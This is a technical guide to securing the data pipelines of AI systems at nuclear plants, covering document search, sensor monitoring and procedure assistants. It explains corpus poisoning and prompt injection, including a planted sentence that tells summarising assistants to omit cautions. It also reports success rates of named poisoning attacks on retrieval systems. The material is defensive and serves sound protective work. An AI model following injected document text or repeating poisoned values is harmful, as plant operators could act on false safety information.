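# Securing the data pipeline of safety-critical AI systems against tampering

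## What these AI systems read and why altered data matter

Operators of nuclear plants, power grids and other critical facilities have begun to use artificial intelligence to search documents, monitor machinery and help staff find the right operating procedure. These systems act on retrieved documents, sensor readings and the text of procedures, which they take in while running. Someone who alters these data can change the information an engineer gets from the system without touching its software, so inspecting the software will not reveal the tampering.

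The data path is the route data takes from its origin to the AI model's input, including every place it is stored or converted. Tampering means deliberate, unauthorised change, insertion, deletion, delay or replay of data anywhere on that path. How much a tamperer can achieve depends a good deal on how close the AI is to the functions that keep a reactor safe, and nuclear power has an unusually explicit scale for measuring that closeness.

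### Safety classes, and where AI sits in them

A system is safety-classified when a facility's rules assign it to a class based on how much safety depends on it. Higher classes have stricter requirements. The international standard IEC 61226 sorts a nuclear plant's instrumentation and control functions into three categories. Category A holds the functions with the principal role in safety, such as automatically shutting down the reactor when a measured value crosses a limit. Category B holds functions that complement these, for instance by bringing the plant to a lasting safe state after the first automatic actions are complete. Category C holds functions with an auxiliary or indirect role.

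The United States instead mainly distinguishes between equipment that is "safety-related" and equipment that is not. Equipment is safety-related if it must keep working during and after the accidents the plant's designers planned for, so that the reactor coolant stays contained, the reactor shuts down and stays shut down, and any radioactive release stays within limits. A later rule sorts equipment into four classes by whether it is safety-related and how much it matters to measured risk. RISC-1 equipment is safety-related and matters a lot to risk, RISC-2 is not safety-related but still matters a lot, RISC-3 is safety-related but matters little, and RISC-4 is not safety-related and matters little.

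Nearly all the AI now used in plants sits below the top of these scales. One reason is that engineers must show in advance how a top-class function will behave, which is hard for a model whose behaviour comes from training data. The Southwest Research Institute reviewed the guides of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and found 71 with potential gaps for AI, as Nuclear Engineering International reports. It judged the guides on safety-related software mostly adequate for AI, but saw a need for more guidance on questions such as whether the training data represent enough states of the plant. An NRC working group has remarked that, without guidance, applicants and reviewers both struggle to tell whether an AI submission is complete. Participants in an OECD Nuclear Energy Agency project saw real value in AI for real-time monitoring but found the technical justification still difficult,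 according to the American Nuclear Society's *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry*. They thought an explainable model is not enough for uses with higher safety consequences.

The other reason is that few people in the industry want AI in safety-critical roles yet. *On-Premise AI Solutions for Nordic Nuclear Applications* (Sütfeld and Thore, 2025) reports interviews with nine employees of Swedish and Finnish plant operators, some of whom were sceptical of such uses. They distrusted AI as a decision-maker and worried that people who supervise a mostly reliable machine stop checking it.

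Systems in the lower classes can still cause harm. Iyengar (2026), in *Public Meeting on Digital Condition Monitoring and Maintenance and Diagnostic (M&D) Centers*, described NRC work on condition monitoring as an alternative to quarterly testing of check valves. Godbole, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined for the NRC how such monitoring could meet the testing rules for active components generally. The AI used this way need not itself be safety-related, but its output would still replace a physical test of equipment that may well be. Iyengar accounts for this by proposing that the level of scrutiny depend on the risk class of the monitored component, what the monitoring does, what happens if it fails and how proven the method is.

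Regulators are also rehearsing reviews of higher-level AI systems. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes a mock safety application for a system that diagnoses faults in the sodium purification loop of an advanced reactor. Its questions for reviewers include whether someone could subvert the model or its infrastructure, with data poisoning as the first example.

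### What plants use now

The best-documented case is Diablo Canyon in California. On 13 November 2024 the plant's owner, PG&E (2024), announced what it described as the first on-site deployment of generative AI at a US nuclear power plant. The software, Neutron Enterprise, is made by the startup Atomic Canyon and finds and summarises documents. In April 2025, according to The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025), its first users could search only public regulatory records, and the plant's own instructions and reports were to be added later. Atomic Canyon's founder, Trey Lauderdale, said "no way in hell I want AI running my nuclear power plant right now", and a PG&E vice president called the software a "copilot", not a "decision-maker".

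The wider rollout began in July 2025, and all 1,300 workers had access by that autumn, according to Business Insider's *California's last nuclear power plant has turned to AI* (2026). The article dates a small pilot to the first half of 2024, which is hard to reconcile with The Markup's account that formal talks only started that spring. The plant has over 9,000 procedures. Reuters put its holdings at 9 million documents, many of them scanned from paper, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI* gives about 2 billion pages, which is too many for people to proofread.

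Accounts differ on whether the tool reaches its records over the internet or an internal network, which matters for protection. Business Insider reports that it reaches six record systems "via the internet, not the cloud". The Markup describes an installation without cloud access, meant to keep sensitive documents on site, and Oak Ridge describes Neutron Enterprise as running behind a company's firewall. An internal network is much more likely, but an assessor would want to check the network diagram.

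A second system, NIVA, serves the whole industry. Austin (2026) presented it in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* at an NRC symposium on 12 March 2026, on behalf of the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which manages the project. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations sponsors it and Atomic Canyon builds it. Austin listed three uses: explaining key topics, searching records of past operating events, and helping to plan the response to degraded equipment. According to a note at the front of the slides, every screenshot showed unverified output. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) reported that the partners announced on 18 August that NIVA was available across the fleet. The troubleshooting part was still in development, with a pilot planned for late 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US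 nuclear fleet*. The partner organisations keep their own data and infrastructure, so a plant that relies on NIVA also relies on each partner to protect its documents, and one altered report could reach many plants at once.

Condition monitoring, which is older and draws less attention, compares live sensor data with a model of healthy behaviour to catch wear before anything breaks. Palo Verde in Arizona began developing a neural-network version in 2017. At the meeting where Iyengar spoke, the supplier Metroscope said more than 80 plants worldwide had its diagnostic software. Nuclear Engineering International reports machine-learning tools at two Constellation plants, Peach Bottom and Limerick. Assistants for reactor operators are still at the research stage. *Bridging AI and nuclear power for enhanced reactor safety* (2026), from Texas A&M University, describes one intended to give operators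 real-time insights into advanced reactors.

### From a document to an answer

Diablo Canyon's tool and NIVA both use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers using passages fetched from a document store, called the retrieval corpus. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process into six stages, from raw sources to delivered output.

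It starts long before anyone asks a question. Software takes each document, turns scanned pages into text by character recognition, and cuts the text into passages of perhaps a few paragraphs. A second model, the embedding model, converts every passage into a vector, a list of numbers placed so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The system stores the vectors in an index. When a worker types a question, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and the system looks for the passages whose vectors point in the most similar direction. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between question *q* and passage *d*:

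$$\text{similarity}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}$$

Real vectors have hundreds of entries, but this example uses two. A question about a pump has the vector (0.6, 0.8), a passage from the right procedure has (0.8, 0.6), and a passage about paint has (1, 0). All three vectors have length 1, so the similarity between two of them is the sum of the products of their matching entries. The question's similarity to the procedure is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and its similarity to the paint passage is 0.60, so the system ranks the procedure higher. The system then pastes the top-ranked passages and the question into one text, the prompt, and the language model writes an answer from it.

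Someone could then add a passage that repeats the question's wording and follows it with a false value. Its vector might be (0.6, 0.8), which would give it a similarity of 1.00 and rank it first. The calculation doesn't measure whether a passage is true, current or approved. Atomic Canyon's head of engineering made a related point about ordinary retrieval mistakes, telling Oak Ridge National Laboratory that a language model given the wrong content will produce falsehoods.

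### From a sensor to a model

A temperature sensor in a pump bearing typically sends an electrical current between 4 and 20 milliamperes. A converter turns the current into a number, and software scales the number to degrees. If the range is 0 to 200 °C, the midpoint of 12 milliamperes means 100 °C. The control system uses the value and passes it to the plant historian, a database that stores time-stamped sensor readings and supplies them to other systems. Many historians save space by dropping points that lie close to a straight line between their neighbours, so the data retrieved later are partly reconstructed. A one-way gateway, hardware that lets data leave the protected network but not enter it, often then sends the readings to a copy of the historian on the office network, where a monitoring model can read them.

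The value can change at each step. If somebody edits the upper end of the scaling range from 200 to 160, the same 12 milliamperes arrives as 80 °C, even though the sensor and its cable are working correctly. The gateway protects the plant from the office network, but it does not protect the copy of the data on the office side.

Two engineers from Curtiss-Wright, which sells the technology, described the system at Palo Verde in Nuclear Engineering International. A neural network uses the current readings and those from several earlier time steps to compute what each sensor should show. The software flags large gaps between expected and actual values, groups them and shows them on a dashboard, where an engineer marks each group as one to acknowledge, watch, report or ignore. In a test on 2017 records, a model trained on three weeks of data picked out the disconnected air hose that had forced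 one reactor to reduce power.

The software uses historian data twice, as the live signal and as the standard for what is normal. It can retrain itself on new data at regular intervals, and if an engineer marks an anomaly as no concern, it becomes less sensitive to that pattern. Both features are sensible, but they mean that false readings can do lasting damage if they stay in the archive long enough, and that the engineers' marks are also worth protecting.

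### From a procedure to a prompt

A controlled procedure is an operating instruction whose text, revision and distribution the plant formally approves and tracks. The approved version is usually a file in a document management system. Software has to extract the plain text before a language model can use it, and this tends to disrupt the layout. For example, a boxed caution above step 12 may end up in a different passage from the step. The assistant then either retrieves the passages that match the question or loads the whole procedure. Either way, the application combines the developer's standing instructions, the procedure text and the worker's question into a single prompt.

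Altered data can reach the same model through more than one source. At the May 2026 meeting where Iyengar spoke, Jake Farber of Idaho National Laboratory presented an AI "co-pilot" that helps engineers find the root cause of a fault. Its inputs include detected anomalies, alarm logs, work orders, past investigations and standard operating procedures. A false entry in any of these could change how the system ranks possible causes.

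### What the data have to be

Four properties matter on every path.

| Property | Meaning | Plant example |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity | Nobody has changed the data without authority | The bolt torque in a pump procedure is the value that the approver signed |
| Authenticity | The data come from the source they claim | A reading labelled "coolant pump 2" comes from the sensor on coolant pump 2 |
| Freshness | The data are recent enough for their use | The pressure on the screen is from this second and not from a recording an hour old |
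| Availability | The data arrive when someone needs them | The assistant can still fetch the emergency procedure during an emergency |

Confidentiality, the protection of secrets, is a separate aim and requires different measures. The four properties in the table can fail one at a time. For example, an intruder could record an hour of normal readings and play them back while a pump overheats. The readings would be unaltered and would have come from the right sensor, so only freshness would have failed.

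El-Khatib and Madani (2026), in *Data Security Challenges in the Integration of IIoT and AI*, outline how such failures might affect a nuclear plant. Falsified readings that look normal could lead operators to delay emergency cooling, and false vibration readings could lead them to shut down the plant unnecessarily. Both scenarios are hypothetical, and the first requires an attacker who can alter the readings the control room uses. Changing only the historian's copy would mislead the monitoring model and the engineers who trust it, but the control-room instruments would remain accurate. The harm would be smaller, though a hidden fault in a coolant pump could still grow for weeks.

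Unintentional errors produce bad data far more often than attackers do. Engineers from Curtiss-Wright described to the same May 2026 meeting a bearing whose oil had warmed by about 20 °F. The control system showed the oil pump as running, but the pump had tripped shortly after starting, without an alarm. Plants have long experience with such errors and handle them with redundant instruments, plausibility limits and second checks.

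Those habits help less against tampering, because they rely on faults being independent of each other and of the checks. If three sensors on one pipe each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of reading wrong in a given hour, and their faults are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong together is about 3 × (1/1,000)², or 3 in a million. A vote among the three therefore protects very well against independent faults. But an intruder with write access to the historian can change all three readings at once, so the probability that they are wrong together becomes the probability of the intrusion. The intruder can also pick values inside the plausibility limits and wait for the hour when they do the most harm.

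The same goes for documents. A fluent wrong answer from AI search gives a worker no reason to search again the old way, and if someone has altered the stored document itself, the old search will lead to the same false text. Lauderdale argued to The Markup that AI search carries little risk because a worker who does not find something can go back to searching the old way, but that argument works only when the AI search comes up empty.

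### Instructions and data in one channel

The problems described so far could also affect conventional programs, since wrong inputs give them wrong results. Language models add a second problem because, unlike conventional programs, they do not reliably keep instructions apart from data. If a field in a conventional program should contain a maximum temperature but contains a sentence, the program reports an error or stores the sentence as text. When programmers fail to keep instructions and data separate, they can fix the mistake. For example, attackers used to insert commands into database queries through web forms. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so the database never executes the input.

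A language model does not separate instructions from data. It receives one sequence of text fragments, called tokens, and predicts the next one. The developer's rules, the worker's question and a paragraph from a maintenance manual all arrive in that sequence. Markers can show where each begins, and training can teach the model to give them different weight, but neither guarantees that the model won't treat text in the manual as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), concludes that developers may never fully eliminate this problem in the way they did for databases.

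Altered text can give a language model false information or unwanted instructions. In corpus poisoning, someone adds or alters documents in a retrieval corpus so that the system gives a chosen wrong answer. For example, if someone changes a torque value from 54 to 45, the model reports 45, even though it is working as designed. In prompt injection, the data contains text that the model treats as an instruction. The torque value might stay correct, but a new sentence lower on the page could instruct any assistant that summarises it to leave out the cautions. A human reader would find that sentence odd and carry on, but a model may follow it. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence prompt injection* lists document chat, where staff ask questions about internal files, among the uses at risk.

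It is useful to distinguish false data from smuggled commands because they need different defences. A filter that looks for commands will not detect a wrong number. Xu and colleagues make the same point about prompt-injection detection in general. In their survey, 42 of the 64 attack studies tamper with the stored knowledge before retrieval, but only 4 of the 56 defence studies intervene at that stage. One document can also carry both a false passage that ranks high in retrieval and a command that takes effect once the model reads it.

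The main risk to sensor feeds is false data. A model that takes in only numbers can't mistake data for instructions, but El-Khatib and Madani warn that carefully shaped values can still make it classify a dangerous state as normal. When a language model receives the readings, they come with sensor names, alarm messages and operators' log entries, any of which can contain a hidden command.

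## Tracing each data path and ranking it by consequence

Before a plant can protect an AI system's data, its staff have to find out where the data come from and who can change them on the way. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture* offers a good basis for this. Operational technology means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical equipment. The guidance recommends recording the purpose of each kind of information, the route it takes and who has access to it. For an AI system, the work comes to six steps:

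1. List every input the system reads while running, including any that the supplier set up.
2. Trace each input back to its origin, which is the person who wrote the text or the instrument that took the measurement.
3. Mark every store, conversion and transfer on the route.
4. At each of these points, record every person, account and program that can write there.
5. Ask what the worst believable false entry would cause.
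6. Rank the path by that consequence.

Tracing backwards from the model is better than tracing forwards from the known sources, because a forward trace misses forgotten sources. Old diagrams are also unreliable. The UK National Cyber Security Centre advises checking them against what engineers know and against passive monitoring, which observes network traffic without adding to it. Passive monitoring is safer than active scanning, which can crash older devices. The finished record also needs protection because it would be very useful to an attacker.

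In *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks in AI-Based Nuclear Power Plant Operator Support System*, Chae, Kim and Koo (2024) examined a diagnosis system under development at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute. They reasoned that a wrong diagnosis shown with high confidence could lead operators into errors, but that large changes to the data might make operators suspicious. The entry to look for in step 5 is therefore the most harmful one that a competent reader would believe.

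### The example assistant

This section applies the steps to an invented assistant that advises control-room operators at a nuclear plant. It searches 40,000 documents, loads 1,200 controlled procedures and reads 2,000 sensor tags, each a named channel for one measurement. It runs on the office network and shows its advice on a separate screen in the control room. It has no control outputs, so it can't open a valve or start a pump.

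That makes 43,200 inputs. At half an hour each, one person would need about 12 years to trace them all. Most inputs share a route with thousands of others, though, so about a dozen traces might cover everything. The table shows the routes for one document, one procedure and one sensor tag, all related to the plant's backup water pumps.

| Item | Write point | Who or what can write there |
|---|---|---|
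| Pump manual | Manufacturer's master file | The manufacturer's technical writers |
| Pump manual | Plant's document store | 80 engineers and the import program |
| Pump manual | Extracted text | The conversion program and 4 IT administrators |
| Pump manual | Search index | The indexing program, the same 4 administrators and the software supplier's support staff |
| Emergency procedure | Approved master file | 6 procedure writers, with a second person's approval |
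| Emergency procedure | Extracted text | The conversion program and the same 4 administrators |
| Tank level | Sensor and its converter | 12 technicians and their calibration tools |
| Tank level | Scaling in the control system | 5 control engineers |
| Tank level | Plant historian | The control system and 3 historian administrators |
| Tank level | Office copy of the historian | The transfer program and the same 4 IT administrators |

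The assistant reads the procedure's extracted text rather than its master file. The plant controls the master file tightly, but four administrators and a program can change the extracted text without anyone's approval. The same administrators can also change the manual's text and the office copy of the tank level. Someone who stole one of their passwords could falsify all three so that they agree, and an operator who checked the assistant's answer by asking it for a second source would find nothing wrong.

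### One false digit in three tiers

Suppose the plant's main pumps stop supplying water to the steam generators, where boiling water carries away the reactor's heat. The reactor shuts down, but its fuel keeps giving off heat, so two backup pumps start, each drawing from its own tank. Under the procedure, operators must switch a pump to another water source when its tank falls to 15%. A tamperer has deleted the 1 from the extracted text, so the assistant shows 5%.

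If the level falls by 10 percentage points an hour and a pump sucks in air and fails at 8%, the pump fails 42 minutes after the operators should have switched. Operators following the false instruction would switch 18 minutes after the failure.

An assessor can judge how serious tampering with a data path would be by using the method in the NRC's draft guide DG-5103, *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants*. The NRC issued the draft for comment in June 2026, and it is not binding. The method starts with the consequences of an attack and considers the attacker's methods last. It covers two consequences: a radioactive release that exceeds the dose limits outside the plant, and harm to the digital functions on which the plant's physical security depends. The analysis has three tiers (facility, function and system), and a plant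 may stop at the tier where it can show that a cyberattack cannot lead to either consequence.

At the facility tier, analysts start from the plant's existing safety studies. They assume that an attacker has compromised a function and ask whether the plant's design still prevents the harm. In an NRC example, an attacker falsifies a gas-cooled reactor's steam temperature reading so that it is too low, and the controller responds by pushing more coolant through the core. The fuel cools, which in this reactor speeds up the nuclear reaction and causes an unrequested rise in power. The suggested remedies are to limit how fast the coolant flow can change and to add separate protection, such as an automatic shutdown.

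In the invented plant, the safety study counts two pumps with two tanks as a safeguard against the failure of either. But the operators use the same procedure for both, so one false digit in it can disable both. The analysis of this entry continues because the operators switch the water source manually. It could probably end here if an automatic switch with its own level sensors did this instead.

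Hahn (2026) explains in *ARCADE & Tier 1 Analysis*, a Sandia National Laboratories presentation, that conventional simulation can't cover all attack sequences because the number of runs grows factorially with the length of the sequence. Five actions can happen in 120 different orders, and ten in about 3.6 million. To find the worst case, someone who knows the plant well therefore has to choose which false entries to examine.

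The function tier deals with access. The NRC lists physical access, wired connections, wireless connections and portable media, and treats the supply chain separately. Analysts assume that an attacker who gains access succeeds at once. A measure counts at this tier only if it blocks access without any action by staff or a digital system. One-way gateways, bans on wireless equipment and inaccessible rooms can qualify. In the example, the extracted text is on an office server that an administrator can reach over the network, so the wired route is open. The plant could move the text and the conversion program to an isolated machine, but that machine would still need to receive new revisions. Some access would remain, so the entry goes to the last tier.

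At the system tier, analysts write out the attacker's technical steps, which here might be to trick an administrator into revealing a password, log in to the conversion server, delete the digit and wait. The plant then chooses controls that prevent, detect or interrupt these steps, such as an alarm when extracted text changes without a new approved revision. Sandia National Laboratories' *Nuclear Energy Cybersecurity by Design* also places passive barriers in the function tier and active measures in the system tier. For novel technologies, which the NRC says include artificial intelligence, the draft calls for using both tiers to confirm that the plant's defensive architecture is sufficient.

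The NRC wrote this method for functions and systems, so applying it to one line of text extends it slightly beyond its intended use. This seems justified for AI. Chae and colleagues argue that plants should identify "critical data assets" as well as the critical digital devices they already protect.

Timing also affects what protection an entry needs. The NRC distinguishes attacks that cause harm directly from those that need a separate event, such as a disturbance in the plant. The false digit does nothing until the main pumps fail. If they fail once in ten years on average, a false digit that stays in place for a year has about a 10% chance of being there when they do. If a weekly check finds it, the chance is at most about 0.2%. Quick detection therefore greatly reduces the risk, unless the attacker can also stop the main pumps.

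### Rank depends on use

The same document store can deserve very different protection depending on what people do with the answers. Suppose a tamperer changes a value in the pump manual or in a report about the pumps:

| Use of the answer | Worst believable result | Time to notice | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a training handout | Trainees learn a wrong figure | Weeks | Low |
| Planning a pump overhaul | A technician fits a part wrongly and the pump fails early | Days | Medium |
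| Advising operators after the main pumps fail | Both backup pumps fail | Less than an hour | High |

A store that serves all three uses needs the protection that the highest-ranked use requires. The plant can reduce the cost of that protection by giving emergency advice its own smaller store. It has to redo the ranking when the use changes, for instance when operators start consulting a tool bought for planners.

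Training ranks low in general, but it should rank higher when operators rely on it to recognise bad advice. If the altered figure stays in the store long enough, operators who learned it in training will later see the same figure on the control-room screen and notice nothing odd.

A data path's network location is a poor substitute for tracing its consequences. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and US and foreign partner agencies, describes language models as typically running on business networks, where they may work on data exported from the plant. If operators read the model's advice during an emergency, data on the business network can affect what happens in the plant, even though a security team might reasonably give that network less protection than the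 reactor's controls.

Sensor tags also differ in how much they influence a model's output. Chae and colleagues calculated how much each plant variable contributed to their model's diagnosis at each moment of three simulated emergencies. The contributions were spread fairly evenly when a pipe break drained coolant, but had one prominent peak when the steam generators lost too much steam. This was a pilot analysis of one model, but a similar calculation could show which of the 2,000 tags in the example deserve attention first. It would have to be combined with an engineer's judgement, because a tag can strongly influence the model and still have little to do with safety.

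### Does it help that an operator decides?

PG&E describes its tool as a copilot and not a decision-maker. On that basis, one could object that false advice should be harmless if a person makes every decision.

The objection is partly right. An assistant without control outputs can't drain a tank by itself, and the human step gives people a chance to catch the error. In its gas-cooled reactor example, the NRC also values slower changes because they leave time for an operator to intervene. But the operator at the imaginary plant looks up the level at which to switch the water source. If the assistant supplies the wrong level, the operator can make a sensible decision based on it and still lose both pumps.

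CISA lists false information given to decision-makers as a cause of unsafe operating conditions and equipment damage. It advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". A plant can follow this advice and still base a safety decision on a number supplied by a model.

The objection would hold if the operator had another source for the same fact that shared no write point with the assistant, had time to consult it, and did so even when the advice looked right. Similarly, the NRC lets a plant take credit for an alternative means of performing an emergency function if that means is independent, the same cyberattack can't affect it, and the emergency plan or a procedure described in the plan covers it.

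In the example, a printed procedure made from the approved master file and a low-level alarm set at 15% with its own wiring to the control panel would both qualify as independent sources. The assistant's display of the tank level would not, because the four administrators can change that too. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses. Experiments are needed to measure how reliably operators do this under pressure, and a plant that can't show that its operators check reliably should rank the path as if nobody checks.

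### Write points that are easy to miss

People tracing a data path tend to look for places where somebody edits a file. They more easily overlook programs that routinely rewrite data and equipment that is brought into the plant only temporarily.

Document conversion is the widest of these openings in the example, because one program writes the text of all 41,200 documents and procedures. Such a program may use a list of rules to correct common misreadings, like the letter O in place of a zero. Someone who adds a rule to that list can change a value in thousands of files without opening any of them.

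An index rebuild, for instance after the embedding model changes, replaces all stored passages and vectors. Whoever selects the source folder determines which texts the assistant can find, and if the folder is an old backup, withdrawn revisions come back. A rebuild also gives every entry a new date, so a false entry no longer stands out as a recent change.

Vendor updates can bring new conversion rules or new standing instructions for the model, and equipment makers send revised manuals and maintenance records. El-Khatib and Madani warn that manipulated maintenance data from a vendor could teach a predictive model to treat early signs of a fault as harmless. The NRC points out that a supplier may also leave open a route of attack that the plant has closed on its own site. The UK National Cyber Security Centre ranks outside connections that can change a system's configuration second, after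 the system's impact, in its priorities for documenting systems.

Maintenance laptops and calibration tools connect directly to instruments on the protected side of the gateway. In an example from the NRC, an attacker compromises a digital calibration system before it reaches the plant, and the system then miscalibrates analogue instruments. The computer that scans portable media for malware also needs attention, because files pass through it on their way to important equipment.

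Operating-experience reports describe events at other plants, so local staff often can't check them against their own equipment. A false report that a certain pump had run safely with its tank at 5% would arrive under a trusted sender's name and seem to confirm the altered procedure.

Finally, some assistants save notes from earlier conversations and retrieve them later alongside the documents. If the example assistant did so, it could store the 5% figure the first time someone asked about the tanks and keep repeating it after the plant corrected the procedure. The trace therefore has to include the assistant among the programs that can write to its inputs, and whoever corrects a document also has to find and delete the notes that came from it.

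## Protecting the document store

A trace shows who can write to the document store, but to choose protections, staff also need to know how a false document can change an answer. According to Mu, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, the retriever has to select the document for the targeted question, and the language model then has to follow it instead of the other passages or its own training. Both conditions are easier to meet because the model receives only a few passages. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) points out that a document resembling the question can displace sound evidence from those passages.

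### What one false document can do

Zou and colleagues established the threat in 2024 with an attack called PoisonedRAG. According to *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026), inserting about five texts per question produced the attacker's chosen wrong answer more than 90% of the time. An attacker who can insert only one text does worse. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) repeated PoisonedRAG with a single text and measured a 48% success rate, counting a success only when a second model judged that the answer endorsed the false claim.

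Later attacks are designed to succeed with one document. To make the false answer credible, CorruptRAG (2025) presents it as an update to an outdated one, while AuthChain (2025) backs it with invented experts or institutions. In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both on small models and measured success rates of 55–77% for CorruptRAG and 53–83% for AuthChain. They also built their own attack, as did Qian. In *DenialRAG*, Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) compared five single-document attacks on eight models. All these studies used public sets of general-knowledge or web-search questions.

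| Study | Corpus | Answering model | Success of one false document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | Samples of 115 to 9,139 passages | Four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters | 61–91% |
| Qian | 361,000 passages | Llama-2-7B | 57.5% |
| Qian | 8.8 million passages | Llama-2-7B | 54.8% |
| Zhurekbay and colleagues, best attack on each question set | Three public question sets | GPT-4o | 41–67% |
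| Zhurekbay and colleagues, best attack on each question set | Three public question sets | GPT-5.5 | 69–91% |

The rows aren't strictly comparable. Zhurekbay and colleagues counted every answer that contained the false claim, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it, so their figures may be somewhat high. Lu and colleagues used tiny corpora, which make retrieval easy. Qian's attacker knew the inner workings of the retriever, and the average success rate fell to 39% when the same documents were used against five other retrievers.

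A bigger store gives only limited protection. Qian found that attacks succeeded 60% of the time with 100,000 passages and 42% with 21 million. If each of the 40,000 documents in the example assistant's store yields nine passages, which is few for a technical manual, the store holds 360,000 passages, much closer in size to Qian's smaller corpus than to the larger one.

A plant also cannot rely on a newer model to resist these attacks. In Zhurekbay and colleagues' tests, AuthChain, which uses invented authorities, succeeded less often on GPT-5.5 than on the older GPT-4o (29–47% against 38–67%), but CorruptRAG, which uses fake updates, succeeded more often (69–91% against 36–57%). On GPT-5.2, a blunter text styled as an instruction did best, at 91–99%. Fake updates are a particular worry for a plant because its documents are constantly revised, so a notice of a changed value looks routine.

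Attacks on plant documents could be more effective than these experiments suggest. Some of Qian's attacks failed because the model already knew the right answer, as with the speed of light. A model is unlikely to know the bolt torque for one plant's pump, so it would probably have no basis for rejecting a false value. The experiments also added false documents beside the true ones. Editing the original is easier, because the passage already ranks high for the right question and there may be no true copy left to contradict it.

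A plant also has an advantage over the open web because it keeps a record of who approved which file, which it can use to check whether an update is real. A defence that looks only at the wording of passages works in what *RAGSentinel* (2026) calls "exactly the space the attacker controls", but the attacker may not control the approval record.

Few studies have examined this kind of protection. Xu and colleagues' survey includes four defences that start at the store. Two of them, D-RAG and Proof-Carrying Answers, deal with provenance, the record of where data came from and who changed them. The other two trace a wrong answer back to the text that caused it. The case for the steps below therefore rests mainly on the known properties of hashes and signatures, and much less on trials with retrieval systems.

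### Controlling what enters the store

In the example, 80 engineers and an import program can write to the document store. The plant could let all of them submit documents to a waiting area, and let only a few document controllers move files from there into the store. Before moving a file, a controller would confirm three things:

- The file came from the sender it names, which the controller checks through a contact the plant already had.
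- The document control system, or the manufacturer's own list, includes this revision.
- The text that the software extracts matches the page that a reader sees.

Comparing the extracted text with the visible page helps against prompt injection. A file can contain text that is too small or too pale for a person to notice, but the conversion program will still extract it.

Reading a document to see whether it looks odd is a weak check. Qian had ten people with experience in language research rate documents for suspiciousness. They flagged 14.7% of the false documents and 7.3% of the sound ones, a difference that could be due to chance. An automatic filter for unnatural wording caught 8.7% of the false ones. The raters judged appearance without looking up facts, so an engineer who compares a new torque value with the manufacturer's drawing should do much better. The admission form should therefore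 include the source the reviewer used for comparison.

If the plant signed all 40,000 documents in a store that has been running for years, it would also certify any that somebody had already altered. Comparing each one with an independent copy would take one person about 11 years at half an hour per document. If 2,000 of them affect emergency advice, checking those would take 1,000 hours, or about seven months. The others could carry a "not verified" label until someone needs them for a higher-priority use.

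### Fingerprints, signatures and the manifest

Once a document has passed these checks, the plant needs a way to detect any later change. A hash function turns a file of any length into a number of fixed length, often called its fingerprint. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and even a tiny change gives a completely different one.

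Simple checksums don't offer this protection. For example, a program that adds up the digits in a torque value gets 9 for both the correct value of 54 and the false value of 45, so it misses the swap. With SHA-256, the probability that two given files share a fingerprint by chance is 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or roughly 1 in 10⁷⁷, and nobody knows a practical way to construct such a pair on purpose.

Someone who can alter a file can often also replace the fingerprint stored next to it. Digital signatures solve this problem. The approver has a pair of mathematically related keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. Signing software combines the private key with the file's fingerprint to produce the signature. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature belongs to that fingerprint, but making a valid signature for a different file requires the private key.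 An administrator in the example could still change the pump manual but could not sign the changed version.

This holds only if the administrators can't access the private key. The plant should keep the key in a hardware device that signs documents without revealing it, on a machine separate from the document store. The person who approves a document should sign it at release, after looking at the exact file that will go into the store. If the import program signs files automatically, it will also sign a file that somebody altered before import.

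Signing files one by one still leaves gaps. A withdrawn revision keeps its valid signature, so an intruder could put it back in place of the current one. An intruder could also delete a file without leaving an invalid signature behind. A signed manifest covers both cases. It lists every approved file with its fingerprint, and whoever approved the files signs the list digitally. Software can compare the store with this list to find files that are missing, superseded, extra or altered. At 200 bytes per entry, the manifest for 40,000 documents is only 8 megabytes.

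The manifest needs a serial number and an expiry date. Without them, an intruder could restore last year's manifest with last year's files, and every signature would be valid. If the plant issues a new manifest every week and the assistant rejects any that is more than eight days old, an intruder can use an old manifest only until it reaches that age. Controlled procedures need tighter timing, because a new revision takes effect at a set time.

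### From the signed file to the retrieved passage

The language model never reads the signed file. It reads passages that a conversion program has extracted from it, and in the example four administrators can change those passages while the signature on the manual remains valid. The protection therefore has to extend to each passage. A record for one passage of the pump manual might look like this:

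| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Pump manual, revision 7, and the file's fingerprint | Software can look the file up in the manifest |
| Position | Page 112, third paragraph | A worker can open the original page |
| Text | Fingerprint of the passage's text | A changed digit shows up |
| Vector | Fingerprint of the stored vector | A changed vector shows up |
| Conversion | Version of the program and of its correction rules | Staff can find every passage that a bad rule affected |

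A conversion machine that the office administrators cannot access should create and sign these records. It checks the source file against the manifest before extracting the text. At 32 bytes each, the text fingerprints of 360,000 passages take up only about 12 megabytes.

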